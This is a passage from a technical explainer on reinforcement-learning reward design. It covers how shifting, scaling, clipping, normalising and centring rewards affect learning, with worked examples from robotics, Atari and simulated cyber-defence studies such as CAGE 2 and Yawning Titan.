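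Subtracting a constant from the bonus corrected this, so it runs from 0 in a new state to a negative number in a familiar one. In the Mountain Car and MiniGrid tasks, DQN with ordinary RND did worse than DQN alone. Subtracting 1.0 made it better than DQN alone, and subtracting 1.5 improved it further. Values between 1.0 and 2.5 worked well. Much larger values slowed learning, because the agent was still exploring when training ended.

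### The missing terminal states

Müller and Kudenko's objection that Sun and colleagues overlook terminal states also matters for interpreting some of these experiments, because the MiniGrid tasks end at a goal. With γ = 0.99, a shift of +1 makes wandering forever worth 100, far more than reaching a goal worth 1. An agent with a positive novelty bonus may therefore stay away from the goal partly because of survival bias, at least until the bonus fades. A negative shift gives the agent another reason to finish, which is what the designer wants in these tasks.

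HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, gives a cleaner test because its episodes always have the same length, so no policy can gain by ending one early or late. Sun and colleagues used a version that gives +1 only when the robot moves forward fast enough. Shifting the reward by -0.5 made the robot learn faster, and shifting it by +0.5 made it learn more slowly. With episode length fixed, the difference must come from learning. The score on Humanoid also rose after a shift of -5, but that result is harder to interpret because the standard version of the task ends when the figure falls, so the shift gives a clumsy figure a reason to fall.

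### Matching a potential to the starting values

Müller and Kudenko ask how a designer can get both good guidance and a good start. Under their condition from the first section, the shaped reward should be above (1 - γ)Q₀ for a move to a higher potential and below it for a move to a lower one.

Even with a perfect potential, an agent can fail to learn if its initial value estimates are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. They used the true value of each state as the potential, so the shaped reward was 0 for every best move and negative for every other move. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or at -1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can identify the best one. An agent that starts at -1 repeats the first action it tries, because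 even a poor move raises the estimate. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly, though their results took longer to become stable. Müller and Kudenko print the best starting value as 0.01, but they describe it as pessimistic about the best moves, which fits -0.01.

A step penalty causes a similar mismatch. If the potential runs from 0 to 1 and each step gives -1, no move before the goal has a positive shaped reward. An agent that starts at 0 then lowers its estimate after good and bad moves alike, and explores systematically when it could be following the guidance. Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding b/(γ - 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward of every step except the last. The right bias is

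b = (1 - γ)Q₀ - r

where r is the step reward. For r = -1 and Q₀ = 0 this gives b = 1, which cancels the step penalty.

The formula was tested in a grid with γ = 0.95, a limit of 250 steps per episode and a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best policy within 250,000 steps if the bias matched the starting estimates, and failed with every other bias tested. With a reward of -1 per step, the matching bias was again the only one that worked, but agents learned the best policy very quickly in some runs and never learned it in the rest.

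The last step of an episode caused the failures. With γ = 0.95, a bias of 1 lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, and the last step adds those 20 back as reward, even if the episode stops in the middle of the grid because time ran out. An agent that had not yet found the goal received a large reward for being in that cell, and in some runs it kept returning there. By contrast, some runs with the wrong bias began to improve late in training, probably because the uncancelled step penalty was still making the agent explore.

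Müller and Kudenko repeated the test with DQN on two standard tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent gets +1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and the potential was higher when the pole was closer to upright. Agents with a bias of zero or below learned faster than agents without shaping, while agents with a positive bias learned almost nothing. The shaping reward on the last step probably explains this too. With γ = 0.99, a bias of +1 lowers the potentials by 100, so the agent gets about +100 when it drops the pole. By the theorem, this cancels over an episode, but the agent receives the +100 long before it has learned what it loses by dropping the pole.

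In Mountain Car, each step gives -1, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the shaping potential was the car's speed. Only biases of 0 and 1 produced agents that reliably reached the top, and a bias of 1, which cancels the penalty, worked better. DQN without shaping did not solve the task reliably, so the exploration from the step penalty was not enough. None of the successful settings showed the split between good and failed runs that occurred in the grid.

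### Learning from recordings, where pessimism helps

In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded steps and can't try anything itself. Optimism is harmful here because if the network overestimates an action that is missing from the recordings, the agent chooses it, and no new experience corrects the mistake. Adding a positive constant to every reward makes the network underestimate unrecorded actions instead. With γ = 0.99, adding 8 to every reward raises the true values by 800. Training moves the estimates for recorded actions towards these higher values, while those for unrecorded actions stay closer to zero, so the agent keeps to recorded actions.

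Sun and colleagues tested reward shifts with two offline methods. BCQ keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and CQL lowers the values of unrecorded ones. The researchers trained both on 10,000 recorded steps from simulated robots. Positive shifts improved the results in every task they report, and negative shifts made them worse. A shift of +8 usually worked well, and with BCQ, +20 and +50 also helped. CQL was more sensitive to the size of the shift, perhaps because it was already pessimistic about unrecorded actions. The best shift was +1 for one set of recordings from the hopping robot and +50 for one set from the walking robot. In tasks that end when a robot falls, a positive shift also rewards survival, so pessimism may not explain the whole improvement.

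In 2023 Li and colleagues found that, on many standard datasets, offline methods learned good and safe policies even from wrong rewards, including zero on every step and the true rewards with their signs reversed. Suppose the recordings show a robot that nearly always walks without falling, and the learning method is pessimistic, assigning a value of -200 to anything outside them. Even if the reward is -1 on every step, walking forever has a return of -100 with γ = 0.99, so the robot learns to stay within the recordings and keep walking. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to this combination of pessimism and recordings that mostly show reasonable behaviour. If the recordings showed just as many ways of lying on the ground, a reward of zero would not favour walking.

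### Policy-gradient methods and the baseline

Policy-gradient methods have no table of estimates for untried actions, so they explore for a different reason. After a negative return, REINFORCE without a baseline makes the chosen action less probable and the other actions more probable. A positive return makes the agent more likely to repeat the action, even if a better one was available.

At the fork from the first section, going left returns -8, going right returns -12, and the agent starts with a probability of one half for each. If the step size is 0.1 and the agent goes right first, the probability of going right drops to 0.23, so the agent will probably try left next. Adding 20 to both returns makes them +12 and +8, and the same first episode then raises the probability of going right to 0.69, although right is still the worse choice. The average update is the same in both cases, but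 an agent with positive returns can become committed to the wrong branch after a few unlucky episodes.

Subtracting a baseline removes the difference. The average return is -10 in the first case and +10 in the second, so in both cases going right has an advantage of -2 and its probability drops to 0.45. A shift can still have two effects after this correction. The first is temporary and occurs because, in practice, the agent has to learn the baseline, which typically starts near zero. Until the baseline adjusts, the shift still raises or lowers the probability of every sampled action. Sun and colleagues mention earlier experiments with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a learned baseline, in which agents learned more slowly with +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere than with 0 at the goal and -1 elsewhere. A baseline that was slow to adjust may have contributed to this result.

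The second part is permanent and comes from the length of the episode. If the left branch takes 8 steps and the right branch takes 12, subtracting another 1 from the reward at each step changes the returns from -8 and -12 to -16 and -24. The baseline moves from -10 to -20, and the advantages grow from +2 and -2 to +4 and -4. This effect is called termination bias, and a baseline can't remove it because the difference between the two returns has grown from 4 to 8.

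A baseline also helps explain why a positive novelty bonus can work well with policy-gradient methods, where researchers had mostly used such bonuses. Subtracting the baseline removes the part of the bonus that all states share, which leaves familiar states with a negative advantage and new states with a positive one. Sun and colleagues had to subtract a constant by hand to get a similar effect in DQN.

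## Multiplying, clipping and normalising rewards

Unlike adding a constant, multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy has the highest return. It can still determine whether an agent finds that policy. The best policy can also change if the designer rewards the agent for acting randomly, clips the rewards or subtracts their average as well.

### What multiplication changes during learning

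If a Q-learning table starts at zero, multiplying every reward by a positive constant k makes every estimate k times as large, so the same action still has the highest estimate. In a policy-gradient method, multiplying the rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100. Sun and colleagues show that, for one method with continuous actions, dividing the learning rate by k restores the original update.

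A neural network that estimates values has no such simple correction. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) analyses a network that learns by plain gradient descent on the squared error. Doubling the targets doubles both the errors and the weights that the last layer needs. The update to the earlier layers is proportional to the product of the errors and these weights, so it quadruples, while the update to the last layer only doubles.

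Many programs, including common versions of PPO, minimise a single loss that combines a policy term, a squared value error and a bonus for randomness. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies the policy term by 10 and the squared error by 100, but leaves the bonus unchanged. The value error can then dominate the updates when the policy and the value estimate share a network.

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a maximum length, which limits how much a single update can change the network. But if nearly every gradient is above the maximum, a disaster and a small mistake change the network by the same amount. The optimiser Adam instead divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam seems to neutralise much of the difference in scale between Atari games. But Adam can't correct the balance between the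 terms of a combined loss, because it receives only the total gradient.

### Why scale matters when randomness earns a bonus

Designers often reward an agent for keeping its policy random, so that it continues to explore. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, H, which is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and log n when it chooses evenly among n actions. The method in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) maximises the expected sum of r + αH, where the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. The best policy is then no longer a single action in each state but a set of probabilities:

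π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a')/α)

The sum runs over all actions a', and Q includes the entropy bonuses that the agent expects later. If the designer multiplies every reward by k, the agent maximises kr + αH, which equals k(r + (α/k)H). The best policy is therefore the same as for the original rewards at a temperature of α/k, so the reward scale acts as an inverse temperature.

At the fork from the first section, going left returns -8 and going right returns -12. If there are no further choices and α = 1, the best policy goes left with probability 0.98. Dividing all rewards by 10 lowers that probability to 0.60. Multiplying them all by 10 makes the agent go left practically always.

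The entropy bonus can also create survival bias. In a maze with four moves per cell, an agent that moves uniformly at random has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. With α = 1 and a step penalty of 1, it gains a net 0.39 per step. Even next to the exit, it gains 0.10 per step by choosing evenly among the three moves that don't lead out. Without discounting, the best policy is never to leave. Doubling the rewards fixes this, because the penalty of 2 is then larger than the maximum bonus of 1.39.

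A penalty for leaving a reference policy, common in training language models, has a similar effect. If the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved, the best policy for a single choice is proportional to

π_ref(a) × exp(Q(a)/β)

If the reference policy goes left at the fork 10% of the time and β = 4, the best policy goes left 23% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 4 raises this to 86%.

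Current methods often adjust the temperature automatically, which *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes as a key advance. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) analyses a version in which the agent maximises reward subject to a minimum entropy. In this version, multiplying the rewards by k leaves the best policy unchanged, because the temperature needed to meet that minimum is also multiplied by k. Until the learned temperature adjusts, however, the agent is too random or not random enough.

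### Clipping and PopArt in Atari games

DQN learned to play many Atari games with one set of learning parameters, although some games give rewards a thousand times larger than others. To make this possible, its designers clipped every reward to the range from -1 to 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as eating a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the agent then maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it earns. The practice has continued. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) describes existing Atari methods as training on only the sign of each reward while measuring performance by the original score.

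Van Hasselt and colleagues' alternative, PopArt, normalises the value network's targets instead of the rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network to output (target - μ)/σ. The program multiplies this output by σ and adds μ to recover a value estimate. Subtracting the mean from the targets is safe even when episodes end, because the program adds it back before computing the next target.

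Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer to keep every value estimate the same. For example, with μ = 0 and σ = 10, an output of -2 represents a value of -20. If a large penalty moves μ to -10 and σ to 40, the same output would represent -90. PopArt therefore adjusts the layer to output -0.25, which still represents -20.

This matters when large penalties are rare. In a test without an agent, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network on targets of up to 1,023, with a target of 65,535 once every 1,000 samples. Plain gradient descent worked best with a step size one tenth of PopArt's, because larger steps did too much damage when the rare target appeared, so it learned the ordinary targets slowly.

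Removing clipping without a replacement made typical gradient sizes differ by a factor of more than a million across 57 Atari games. With PopArt, 95% of games had typical gradient sizes between about 1 and 20. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 games, and it learned to hunt ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Time Pilot*, it learned to shoot the mothership for a large immediate reward, while the clipped agent shot at everything and scored more over a whole game. Clipping had removed the extra incentive to shoot the mothership, which the PopArt agent pursued because its discount factor of γ = 0.99 gave too little weight to later rewards.

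### Dividing by a running standard deviation

Another common method divides the rewards by a running standard deviation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the standard deviation of the discounted return in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They don't subtract the mean, because that could change the best policy in tasks where episodes can end. Without the division, their agent's average score on 57 simulated control tasks fell from 0.892 to 0.852. The largest drop, from 1.617 to 1.395, was on five robot tasks whose rewards vary widely.

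If returns barely vary, dividing rewards by the standard deviation of returns makes the rewards very large. Lee and colleagues prevent this by also using the highest return so far to limit the scaled rewards. Their formula, as printed, does not limit them in a task with only penalties, because the highest return is never above zero.

The divisor also changes as the agent improves. Suppose an outage gives a reward of -10 and the standard deviation is 10 early in training, so the scaled reward is -1. Once the agent has learned to prevent most outages, the standard deviation might fall to 1, making the scaled reward for the same outage -10. Old value estimates are then wrong by a factor of 10. If the entropy bonus is fixed, the larger scaled rewards also make the best policy less random. *K-Score* (2026) criticises running averages for this reason and instead tracks the signal with a Kalman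 filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

Policy-gradient programs often normalise the advantages in each batch instead, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this changes the exact direction of the gradient but often helps in practice, especially with large batches. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that in language-model training, normalising within a group of answers can make large and small differences in quality look alike.

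*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that normalising the returns cancels both multiplication and constant shifts. The proof assumes that a shift adds the same amount to every return, which isn't true of a per-step shift when episodes differ in length. In the maze with the pit, the returns are -3 for jumping and -20 for walking to the exit. Normalised over one episode of each, they become +1 and -1. Adding 2 to every step reward changes the returns to +3 and +20, which normalise to -1 and +1, so the shift still reverses the preference.

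### Subtracting the average reward

In a task that never ends, most of a state's value may be a constant that all states share. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits each state's value under a policy into this constant, r̄/(1 - γ), where r̄ is the policy's average reward per step, and a smaller part that differs between states. In the paper's example, an agent cycles through three states and gets +3 on one of the three moves and 0 on the other two. With γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so a 1% error in a network's estimates can hide the differences. If the agent subtracts the average reward of 1 from each reward, the values become 1.01, -1.01 and -0.01.

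The agent has to estimate the average as it learns. A running average of past rewards is the simplest choice, but it measures the policy that collected the data, including its random moves, and not the policy the agent is learning. Naik and colleagues therefore use the error in the value estimate:

δ = r - r̄ + γ max Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)

The agent adds αδ to Q(s, a), as in ordinary Q-learning, and also adds ηαδ to r̄, where η is a positive constant. If outcomes are consistently better than expected, both estimates rise.

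In a test of reward centring, an agent managed a queue by accepting or rejecting jobs of different priority. With γ = 0.999, typical learned values were about 1,434 without centring and 0.5 with it. Adding a constant between -8 and 8 to every reward changed how ordinary Q-learning performed but made almost no difference with centring.

Wan and colleagues found the same problem in larger tasks. When they added 100 to every reward, which raises values by 10,000 at γ = 0.99, nearly every combination of method and robot task did much worse, and some agents did worse than random movement. Centring prevented this. It also helped when rewards were not shifted. On 15 robot tasks, it improved performance by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for soft actor-critic and 9% for PPO. The soft actor-critic gain comes almost entirely from one swimming task, and the average over the other 14 is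 about 7%.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found that soft actor-critic was less sensitive to the discount factor when it centred rewards with a simple running average, though very high discount factors still hurt performance in some tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) warns that estimating the average reward from the temporal-difference error can become unstable in deep networks, and proposes a different way to compute that error.

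Centring subtracts the same amount, the average reward, from every reward. This doesn't change the best policy in tasks that never end, but it can when episodes differ in length. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid with a reward of -1 per step until the goal. The average is -1, so every centred reward is 0 and all policies are equally good. Likewise, if a walking robot earns 2 on every step until it falls, centring makes every reward 0, and staying upright earns no more than falling.

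A designer can avoid the problem by letting the task continue after a fall and penalising the reset, but this changes what the agent should do. When Wan and colleagues set the penalty at 10, their simulated humanoid, trained with soft actor-critic, fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times when it had learned in ordinary episodes. It still received more reward per step, 8.0 against 6.2, because faster movement made up for the falls.

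### Clipping the penalties of a cyber-defence task

CAGE Challenge 2 is a public competition in which an agent defends a simulated factory network of 13 machines. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the task and its reward. The network is divided into user machines, enterprise servers, and an operational part with the server that the factory depends on. The attacker starts on one user machine, from which the defender can't remove it, and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

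Two scripted attackers do this differently. B-line knows the network and takes a short route to the server, while Meander takes over every machine it can in one part before moving to the next. The defender has 145 actions. It can analyse a machine, set up decoys, remove an intruder that doesn't yet have full control, or restore a machine to a clean state. Its reward on each step is

r = -0.1 × (hosts - 1) - servers - restore - 10 × impact

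Here "hosts" and "servers" count the machines under the attacker's full control, "restore" is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and "impact" is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from the hosts because the attacker always holds one machine. A perfect defence scores zero. Every episode lasts a fixed 30, 50 or 100 steps, so the defender can't avoid penalties by ending it early, and adding a constant to every reward would not change the best policy.

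Clipping would. The table shows each event's reward on its own.

| Event | Standard reward | Clipped to -1 to 1 | Sign only | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker controls another user machine | -0.1 | -0.1 | -1 | -0.01 |
| Attacker controls a server | -1 | -1 | -1 | -0.1 |
| Defender restores a machine | -1 | -1 | -1 | -0.1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | -10 | -1 | -1 | -1 |

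After clipping, the penalty for an outage is no larger than the penalty for restoring one machine. Suppose a precautionary restore has a 30% chance of preventing a one-step outage. Under the standard reward, the restore incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids an average penalty of 3, so it is worthwhile. After clipping, it still incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids only 0.3 on average. The problem is worse if the program clips the total for the step, because the total is already -1 once the attacker controls a server, and an outage adds no further penalty.

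### Changing the rewards in CAGE 2

In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) tested several changes to these rewards. They started from the competition's winning agent, which combines PPO with a fixed rule for choosing decoys. The organisers had since fixed two bugs, so Bates and colleagues retrained the agent. The retrained agent's average score over 100 steps against B-line was -15.99, compared with -13.76 in the original competition.

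They trained 15 agents for each reward and attacker, with 75,000 episodes per agent, then tested them for 1,000 episodes at each length. The scores below use the standard penalties, whatever reward the agent learned from. Each cell gives the average scores for 30, 50 and 100 steps.

| Training reward | Values replacing 0, -0.1, -1, -10 | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
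| Standard | unchanged | -4.23, -7.60, -15.99 | -5.62, -8.89, -17.00 |
| All divided by 10 | 0, -0.01, -0.1, -1 | -4.25, -7.59, -15.95 | -7.08, -17.00, -43.70 |
| All multiplied by 10 | 0, -1, -10, -100 | -4.25, -7.65, -16.13 | -5.63, -8.89, -17.24 |
| Only larger penalties multiplied by 10 | 0, -0.1, -10, -100 | -4.18, -7.47, -15.68 | -6.81, -16.27, -42.21 |
| Small positive reward | 0.1, -0.1, -1, -10 | -4.07, -7.35, -15.46 | -5.64, -8.89, -17.01 |
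| Large positive reward | 1, -0.1, -1, -10 | -4.21, -7.48, -15.85 | -5.70, -8.96, -17.21 |
| Standard plus curiosity | unchanged | -4.48, -8.30, -18.13 | -6.03, -9.74, -18.97 |

Against B-line, the size of the penalties affected how fast agents learned but had little effect on their final score. Agents with larger penalties did best over the first 10,000 episodes, and agents with penalties divided by 10 took longest to catch up. Bates and colleagues attribute the delay to a weak learning signal.

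Dividing the rewards by 10 led to a far worse final score against Meander, although it doesn't change which policy has the highest return. The entropy bonus may be partly responsible, because its coefficient stayed at 0.01, which gave it ten times as much weight relative to the penalties.

Multiplying only the larger penalties gave an equally bad score, but in this case the best policy may have changed. Under the standard reward, restoring a user machine incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids a penalty of 0.1 per step, so it breaks even after 10 steps. If the penalty for restoring rises to 10 and the per-step penalty stays at 0.1, breaking even takes 100 steps, which is the whole episode. Meander takes over many user machines, while B-line needs only a few. In the second half of a 100-step episode, the agents in both failed settings lost about 0.5 per step, compared with 0.16 for the standard agent.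 A single outage carries a penalty of at least 10, so these agents probably protected the critical server but left several user machines compromised.

The positive rewards replaced the zero that the agent normally receives when nothing is wrong. Steps with a penalty got no bonus, so the change was not a constant shift. With the large bonus, a step with one compromised user machine was worse than a clean step by 1.1 instead of 0.1. Both bonuses slightly improved the scores against B-line, but Bates and colleagues found no statistically significant gain. Against Meander, the small bonus made no difference and the large one was slightly worse. The agents did not learn to keep the bonus by avoiding checks on suspicious machines. Their scores varied less than the standard agent's against B-line, but more against Meander over 100 steps.

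The curiosity bonus rewarded the agent for reaching situations it could not predict. A network predicted the features of the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the bonus grew with the prediction error. With the bonus, the agent learned no faster and its final scores were worse against both attackers. The standard deviation of the scores over 100 steps against B-line rose from 5.5 to 10.0. Raising the bonus scale from 0.01 to 1 didn't help in a small test with one agent.

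Curiosity had helped earlier CAGE agents against B-line, but those agents were trained before the bug fixes and without the decoy rule. Bates and colleagues suggest that the rule left less to explore, and that some of the earlier gains may have come from exploiting the bugs. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) still uses the standard penalties and compares them with much sparser rewards.

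## Experiments comparing penalties, positive rewards and sparse rewards

Vasan and colleagues trained their best robot arms with a penalty of 1 on every step, while Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis trained their best cyber defenders with a reward of 1 for a clean network. The two rewards have nearly the same form, even though the results seem to disagree about which sign a designer should choose. Both distinguish the goal from all other states, which they treat alike. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and they call a reward dense if it also grades the states in between.

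### Three rewards for a reaching task

Vasan and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to move its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. The hard version has a smaller target. They trained soft actor-critic 30 times on each of three rewards, using the same settings.

| Reward | Value on each step | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | +1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | after 1,000 steps |
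| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | -1 | when the fingertip is in the target and has almost stopped |

Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also gave the most uneven learning curves. But when Vasan and colleagues tested the finished policies, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it for longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they matched the policies trained on that reward in the easy task and beat them in the hard one. Policies trained on the other two rewards did badly at the minimum-time task because they had trouble slowing the fingertip almost to a stop.

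The sign of the reward doesn't explain this result. With γ = 0.99, which Vasan and colleagues used, an arm that reaches the target after n steps and stays there has a return of about 100 × 0.99ⁿ under the contact reward and about 100 × 0.99ⁿ - 100 under the minimum-time reward. Arriving after 50 steps instead of 100 raises the return by about 24 in both cases, so both rewards give the same incentive to arrive sooner.

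The minimum-time task also differs in that the episode ends at the goal and the arm has to stop there. Under the contact reward, an arm that arrives early spends the rest of its 1,000 steps in the target, so it gets less practice at reaching. An arm that has learned to stop is also less likely to drift out again. Vasan and colleagues did not test these features separately. A reward of -1 outside the target and 0 inside, with episodes of 1,000 steps, would have isolated the effect of the reward's sign.

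### How often an untrained robot reaches the goal

A step penalty can encourage exploration, but it doesn't indicate the direction of the goal. The agent learns the direction only after reaching the goal, when the penalties stop. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained policy, which moved at random, reached the goal in 20,000 steps.

The number of hits depended heavily on the time limit. A long limit gives the agent more time to reach the goal, but it can leave the agent stuck in an uninformative position that a reset would have ended. In Reacher and in Ball-in-Cup, where the agent must swing a ball into a cup, agents learned better with time limits that produced more hits. A designer can choose the limit on this basis without changing which policy is best, because the episode continues after a reset in this set-up.

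From these simulations, Vasan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that 10 hits in 20,000 steps are enough for successful learning. Their program stores the last 100,000 steps, which at that rate include about 50 hits. It draws 256 stored steps for each update, so about one update in eight includes a hit. The threshold may therefore not carry over to a program with a different memory or batch size.

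They then applied the rule to four real robots that learned from camera images, with a reward of -1 on every step.

| Robot | Task | Time limit | Random hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | bring a wrist camera close to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 seconds | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm | move the fingertip to a red target on a screen | 6 seconds | 14.4 | 100,000 |
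| Create, a mobile robot | drive to a green sticky note | 15 seconds | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small mobile robot | approach its charger and centre it in view | 30 seconds | 11.0 | 160,000 |

The robots learned all four tasks, with five runs of each. Vector needed the most experience, about 4.4 hours. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a guiding reward. The evidence that learning fails below the threshold comes from the simulations, because every robot task was above it at the chosen time limit.

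### Five rewards for a cyber defender

In 2026, Bates and colleagues compared five reward functions, mostly in a simulator called Yawning Titan. The simulated network is a chain of 2 to 50 machines, and an attacker enters at a fixed machine and spreads. On each step the attacker attacks with probability 0.9, always successfully, and otherwise does nothing. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine, and in an extended version it can also place decoys. Episodes last 100 steps. They also used a second simulator, MiniCAGE, which is a faster version of the CAGE 2 task from the previous section.

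Simulators usually score a defender by the state at the end of each step, so the score doesn't count a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step. Bates and colleagues therefore use a ground-truth score, which is the larger of two counts of compromised machines, one taken between the two moves and one at the end of the step. A step with three compromised machines in the middle and two at the end scores 3. Lower scores are better, and the score doesn't depend on the training reward. In Yawning Titan, the best possible average is 0.9 when the attacker moves first and 0 when the defender moves first and has decoys.

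They also measured risk and reliability. The risk measure is the average score in the worst 5% of cases. One reliability measure is how widely a training curve fluctuates after its trend is removed. The table gives results for agents trained with PPO, with 25 runs per setting. The Yawning Titan figures are for the version with decoys, averaged over all network sizes and move orders.

| Reward | Yawning Titan: score | Worst 5% | Fluctuation (thousandths) | MiniCAGE: score | Worst 5% |
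|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.11 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| -1 for total compromise | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.09 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Both of these | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| -1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | 2.33 | not tested | not tested |
| Dense penalties including actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 2.45 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In MiniCAGE, the second-row penalty applies when the attacker disrupts the operational server, the clean-network reward also requires the attacker to be confined to the user machines, and the last row is the standard CAGE reward.

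In Yawning Titan, the two rewards for a clean network clearly worked best, especially in big networks. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these two rewards reached the best possible score, while no agent trained on the other three rewards did.

The reliability results are harder to interpret. With 50 machines, the per-machine penalty can range from 0 to -50 on each step, while the clean-network reward is always 0 or 1. The fluctuation measure, as defined, does not correct for this difference in scale. Fluctuation can also be low because an agent has stopped improving, as happened with the total-compromise penalty. The spread between runs, a second measure of reliability, was not consistently lower with the sparse rewards.

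The MiniCAGE results are closer. The 95% intervals for the clean-network reward (1.24 to 1.34) and the standard reward (1.31 to 1.51) overlap slightly, and the worst 5% of results were much better with the standard reward. The agents also defended the network differently. With the clean-network reward, the attacker had full control of an enterprise machine about 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 with the standard reward. Agents trained with the clean-network reward restored machines less often (66 times instead of 86), even though that reward did not penalise restoring. But the attacker disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03.

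The clean-network agents averaged -1.37 per step on the standard CAGE reward, which has a larger penalty for disruptions, while the standard agents averaged -0.99 and agents trained on the combined reward averaged -1.01. The ground-truth score counts every machine equally, so the ranking depends partly on how much worse an outage is than a compromised machine.

### Two ways for a rare penalty to fail

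Agents trained with the penalty for total compromise did worst in both simulators, apparently for different reasons. In Yawning Titan, with decoys and the attacker moving first, these agents had an average episode reward of 0.0, the highest possible under this penalty, yet the attacker held 9.3 machines on average. More training would not have helped, because the reward is the same whether the attacker holds 1 or 49 of the 50 machines.

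In MiniCAGE, the penalty applied to disruptions of the operational server, so it matched an important part of the goal. Yet agents trained on it allowed 4.93 disruptions per episode, compared with 0.03 for the standard agents. They had failed to find a policy that scored much better under their own reward. Bates and colleagues point out that a penalty for a bad outcome gives less information as the defender improves, because the outcome becomes rarer.

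### Separating the sign from the sparsity

All the rewards that did badly in Yawning Titan consist only of penalties, so their negative sign could have caused the poor results. Bates and colleagues tested this in an appendix with a network of 10 machines. They subtracted 1 from the clean-network reward, making it 0 for a clean network and -1 otherwise. They also added 10 to the per-machine penalty, making it +1 for every uncompromised machine. Because every episode lasts 100 steps, neither shift changes which policy is best. The table gives ground-truth scores, again with 25 runs per setting.

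| First to move | Decoys | Clean +1, otherwise 0 | Clean 0, otherwise -1 | -1 per compromised machine | +1 per uncompromised machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | no | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| Defender | no | 3.91 | 2.61 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| Random | no | 1.35 | 1.35 | 6.85 | 6.43 |
| Attacker | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| Defender | yes | 0 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.15 |
| Random | yes | 0.99 | 1.22 | 6.33 | 6.80 |

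Changing the reward's sign usually made little difference, while changing from a sparse to a dense reward often made a large one. The shifted clean-network reward gives -1 whenever the network is not clean. This is the same form as Vasan and colleagues' step penalty, except that the clean-network episode doesn't end at the goal. The two groups' best-performing rewards therefore give the agent nearly the same information.

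In the second row, where the defender moves first and has no decoys, the dense rewards did better. The attacker moves last there, so a step can end with a clean network only if the attacker does nothing, which happens one time in ten. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, tested this case across network sizes. With 2 machines, the clean-network reward gave the best possible score of 0.90, compared with 1.22 for the per-machine penalty. With 20 machines the penalty did better, scoring 2.88 compared with 6.98, and with 50 it scored 8.30 compared with 12.68.

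When the attacker moved first, the same clean-network reward gave a score of 0.90 at every network size. It also gave a perfect score in networks of up to 20 machines when the defender moved first and had decoys, which can keep the network clean. Because the defender's chances of earning the reward varied across these tests while its definition stayed the same, they are the most direct evidence that how often the defender receives the reward matters.

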